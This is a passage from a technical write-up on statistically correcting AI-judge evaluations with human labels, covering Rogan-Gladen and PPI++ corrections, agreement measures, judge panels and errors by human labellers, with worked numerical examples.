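Lee and colleagues give an example where about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 0.1 wide. This case is favourable because the corrected rate is 0 and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. The formula they print gives a width of about 0.13 for this case. For the same judge and a corrected rate of 0.5, the interval would be 0.18 wide. In their test on real data, where people had voted on which of two chatbot answers was better, the average widths were 0.18 to 0.27. These intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, or slightly more often.

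Two studies of text judges show how the correction can fail. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which the judge reported no defects, although people confirmed 23. When p is 0, the formula can't return anything above 0, so if a judge never reports an invented detail, correcting its rate won't show how many there are.

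*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example of reporting. It gives the counts behind its judge's sensitivity (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94). Its intervals come from resampling whole papers 10,000 times and drawing new values of sensitivity and specificity each time. An image pipeline could resample whole features, because all the test images for one feature depend on the same label.

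A comparison of two pipelines needs an interval for the difference between them that combines the uncertainty of both. In one comparison of two conditions, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found that the corrected difference could be anywhere from −0.146 to +0.197, so the data couldn't show which condition was better.

### Prediction-powered inference

Rogan-Gladen works for yes-or-no answers. Prediction-powered inference also works for grades, and it is simpler to explain. It takes the judge's average on many items and adds the average difference between human and judge on a few:

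estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the labelled items

Suppose a VLM judge grades 5,000 explanations from 1 to 5 and the average is 4.0. People grade a random 200 of them without seeing the judge's grades. The human grades average 3.3, and the judge's grades on the same 200 average 3.9. The judge's grades are 0.6 too high on average in this sample, so the estimated average human grade for all 5,000 is 4.0 − 0.6 = 3.4.

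The human average of 3.3 is already an unbiased estimate. The judge helps correct for chance in which explanations were sampled, since, judging by its grades, the 200 explanations seem slightly worse than the rest. If the human grades have a standard deviation of 1.3 and the differences between human and judge grades have a standard deviation of 1.1, this correction reduces the 95 percent margin of error from ±0.18 to about ±0.15.

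A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) writes it, in effect, as

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the labelled items)

Setting λ = 1 gives the estimate above, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's grades. The method chooses λ to make the variance small. If the judge's grades have a standard deviation of 1, the best λ in the example is about 0.74 and the estimate is 3.37. This estimate is about as precise as one from 290 human grades alone, so the judge's 5,000 grades improved precision about as much as 90 more human grades would have.

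### How much labelling a judge can save

With unlimited judge grades and the best λ, the variance is

(variance of the human grades / number of human labels) × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge grades. The judge therefore saves at most a fraction ρ² of the human labels. The three VLM judges tested by Kumar and colleagues had correlations of 0.30 to 0.46 with human grades, so they would save at most 9 to 21 percent. Halving the labelling takes a correlation of 0.71, and cutting it by nine tenths takes 0.95. A larger test set doesn't change this limit.

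The next table compares the two corrections for yes-or-no answers. It assumes that sensitivity and specificity are equal, that half of the images show the concept, that people label 200 images and that the judge labels an unlimited number. The margins are in percentage points:

| Sensitivity and specificity | s + t − 1 | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | ±3.4 | ±3.0 |
| 0.85 | 0.7 | ±7.1 | ±4.9 |
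| 0.70 | 0.4 | ±15.9 | ±6.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | ±33.9 | ±6.8 |

Using the 200 human labels alone would give ±6.9. With a weak judge, PPI++ falls back on the human labels. Rogan-Gladen uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to estimate directly how common the concept is.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan-Gladen correction is more precise than human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 even in the best case, when the true rate is 0.5. At a true rate of 0.95, they must be above about 0.96. None of seven judges was accurate enough on the chatbot comparisons, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another text benchmark.

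These limits apply to estimates of an average, but a judge can still help find individual explanations that people should check. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers a method for calculating how many human labels are needed for a given precision. It limits full replacement of people to cases where the criterion is well defined and mistakes have limited consequences. A yes-or-no question about carpet fits these conditions better than a grade for how convincing an explanation is.

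### When the corrections fail

Rogan-Gladen assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled sample and the rest of the data. Prediction-powered inference assumes this of the average difference between human and judge labels, which depends on how common the concept is as well as on the error rates.

Suppose half of the labelled images show patterned carpet, and the judge has the usual sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.9. It marks 45 percent of the labelled images as showing carpet, 5 points too few. If 95 percent of the new images show carpet, the judge marks 76.5 percent. Adding 5 points gives 81.5 percent, still 13.5 points too low, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction gives 95 percent.

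*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this advantage in experiments comparing Rogan-Gladen with a method that learns how a judge's graded scores relate to the true labels. When the share of positive labels differed between the labelled sample and the test data, the learned method was off by up to 0.14, while Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007. When the shares matched, the learned method's intervals were about nine times narrower than Rogan-Gladen's. The learned method is therefore the better choice when the labels come from a random sample of the data being corrected, and Rogan-Gladen is safer when the labels were collected earlier.

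According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the labelled sample for the Rogan-Gladen correction can in principle be reused for several models if the judge makes the same errors on all of them, while PPI++ needs new labels for each model. But in an explanation pipeline, a new describer may change the judge's errors by using vaguer words or more convincing arguments.

Cai and colleagues' average rejection rates show how serious this can be. If half of a VLM's answers are correct and all of them come with plausible justifications, their judges would accept 78.9 percent. Without explanations, the same judges had a sensitivity of 0.767 and a specificity of 0.424. Correcting with these rates gives

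(0.789 + 0.424 − 1) / (0.767 + 0.424 − 1) ≈ 1.11

The estimated share of correct answers is 111 percent, but the true share is 50 percent. The error is easy to notice here because a share can't exceed 100 percent. If only 20 percent of the answers were correct, the same mistake would give an estimate of about 84 percent, which is plausible and could easily be published.

Changing the judge's prompt, its model version or the way it receives images can also change its error rates, so they must be estimated again with new human labels. If the errors depend on wording, Lee and colleagues suggest grouping the responses, for example into short and long ones, correcting each group separately and then combining the results. This requires human labels for each group.

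Correcting grades also takes more human labels. The correction depends on how often the judge gives each grade to items that people would grade the same way. For a five-point scale, that means estimating 20 separate probabilities, instead of two for a yes-or-no verdict. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that favoured the middle of a six-point scale, with 1,000 items and 200 labelled ones. The correction removed most of the bias but raised the standard error for the most common grade from 3.4 items to 11.8.

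### Agreement with other judges and with people

Many papers report how often judges agree instead of their error rates. Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a person and a judge each mark 10 percent of the images as showing carpet, and they give the same answer for 85 percent of images. If they answered at random at these rates, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82 percent. Chance-corrected agreement is

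(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 0.03 / 0.18 ≈ 0.17. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In this example, the judge found only a quarter of the images that the person marked. This version is Cohen's kappa. Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea but also handles several raters and graded scales:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

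*What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) provides favourable evidence from a benchmark of questions about images from Korean online communities. The main judge, GPT-5 mini, grades each answer against a checklist. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded 250 of the answers. Agreement among the four judges (alpha) was 0.867, above the usual threshold of 0.80, so the scores were not peculiar to one judge.

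The sample had equal numbers of answers from each part of the score range, which tends to raise alpha because chance disagreement is larger when scores are spread out. The judges also graded whether an answer's text contained what the checklist asked for, which takes much less visual skill than deciding whether a photograph shows a floral motif.

High agreement among judges doesn't show that they are right. If four judges all mistake the same carpets for dog fur, alpha is 1. Choi and colleagues therefore also had four people rate how appropriate GPT-5 mini's judgments were, and they report a correlation of 0.820. But seeing the judgments may have influenced these people, and they might have graded differently if they had seen only the answer and the checklist. In the cases with low agreement, the researchers found that the judge had mostly been too lenient or had matched keywords superficially.

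### Panels of judges

Averaging several judges reduces the errors they don't share. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 20 percent of images. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 10 percent. If instead all three are wrong together on 10 percent of images and err independently on the rest, the majority is wrong on about 13 percent. Adding more judges would bring the 13 percent closer to 10 percent but never below it.

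A panel's average grade can also be too generous. In *A Progressive Evaluation Framework for Multicultural Analysis of Story Visualization*, Kapuriya, Hatami and Buitelaar (2025) averaged the grades that Gemini Pro 2.0, Qwen2.5-VL and Maya gave to picture stories made by image generators. The panel's average was higher than the human raters' in all 18 combinations of three generators, three languages and two datasets, by 0.8 to 1.5 points on a five-point scale. For example, the panel gave one generator's English stories from a cartoon dataset 3.97, while people gave them 2.88.

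People and the panel graded different samples of stories, so these gaps don't measure the panel's bias exactly. Each human average also comes from only a few stories. Still, chance is unlikely to explain 18 gaps in the same direction. People and the panel also sometimes ranked the generators differently. For Hindi stories from the cartoon dataset, the panel gave its highest grade to the generator that people graded lowest of the three.

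A pipeline can treat the panel's combined verdict as the output of a single judge and correct it with human labels. Labeling only the images on which the panel disagrees would not be enough, because that sample would leave out every mistake all the judges share.

### Are people a good enough standard?

Human labellers also make mistakes. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured how often crowd workers mislabel images for neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard". Nine workers labelled each of 300 images, and about 13 percent of individual answers were wrong.

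Errors in the human labels make a judge look worse than it is, so the correction overshoots. Take the carpet judge again, and suppose that half of the labelled images show carpet and people's mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the judge's. These are the results when a majority vote settles each label:

| People per image | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | Corrected rate (truth: 0.95) |
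|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

If human labelers and the judge miss the same things, such as a small mat in a dark corner, the judge looks more accurate than it is and the correction is too small.

Rare concepts are harder because most of the positive answers are mistakes. If 1 percent of images show a lizard and each person is wrong 13 percent of the time, an image with two "yes" answers out of three has only about a 6 percent chance of showing one. Three "yes" answers raise the chance to about 75 percent. A majority vote would count both images as lizards. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule to turn the answers into a probability, starting from how common the concept is. They report that this reaches the same accuracy with about a fifth of the ratings.

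One version of their method takes the starting probability for each image from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. This is efficient for scoring explanations, but when checking a judge, it could introduce the judge's mistakes into the human labels if the judge and SigLIP misread images in similar ways.

They also show people mostly images that strongly activate the neuron and that SigLIP rates as likely to contain the concept, then weight each image to correct for its chance of selection. Estimating the correlation between a neuron's activity and a concept this way took about 30 times fewer labels than uniform random sampling. Together with the Bayesian step, this cut the cost of their study from an estimated $108,000 to $720. A judge's calibration sample could use similar weights, as long as every image has some chance of selection.

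People can also use shortcuts in the tasks they are given. In an older test of vision features, participants saw images that strongly activated a feature and images that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which carry little information about the feature. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0 percent of the time for features from the vision model ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for those from ViT-B/32. Apparently, they could rule out an image that resembled the weakly activating examples.

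These baselines change which model looks easier to interpret. In the original study, participants scored 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for ViT-B/32. But the ResNet-50 score is about 23 points above its new baseline, while the ViT-B/32 score is about 26 points above its own. Human tests therefore need uninformative controls as much as model judges need shuffled explanations.

People's confidence is also a weak guide to whether they are right. Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe features of six vision models from nine strongly activating images, heatmaps and a synthetic image. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but their descriptions of those features agreed with each other the least, and they were worst at clicking where those features would be active in a new image. With only six models, the overall relation between confidence and the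 other measures is uncertain, but discarding the labels people feel unsure about may not remove the wrong ones.

People often describe the same feature differently, so one person's description is a poor standard for judging another's. Asking people whether a particular photograph shows patterned carpet is a narrower task, and their answers can be compared with the feature's recorded activity to test whether the label "patterned carpet" fits. There is normally no such record for explanations of a VLM's answers. People can check whether the carpet has a floral motif, but they can't see whether the VLM used that motif to reach its answer.
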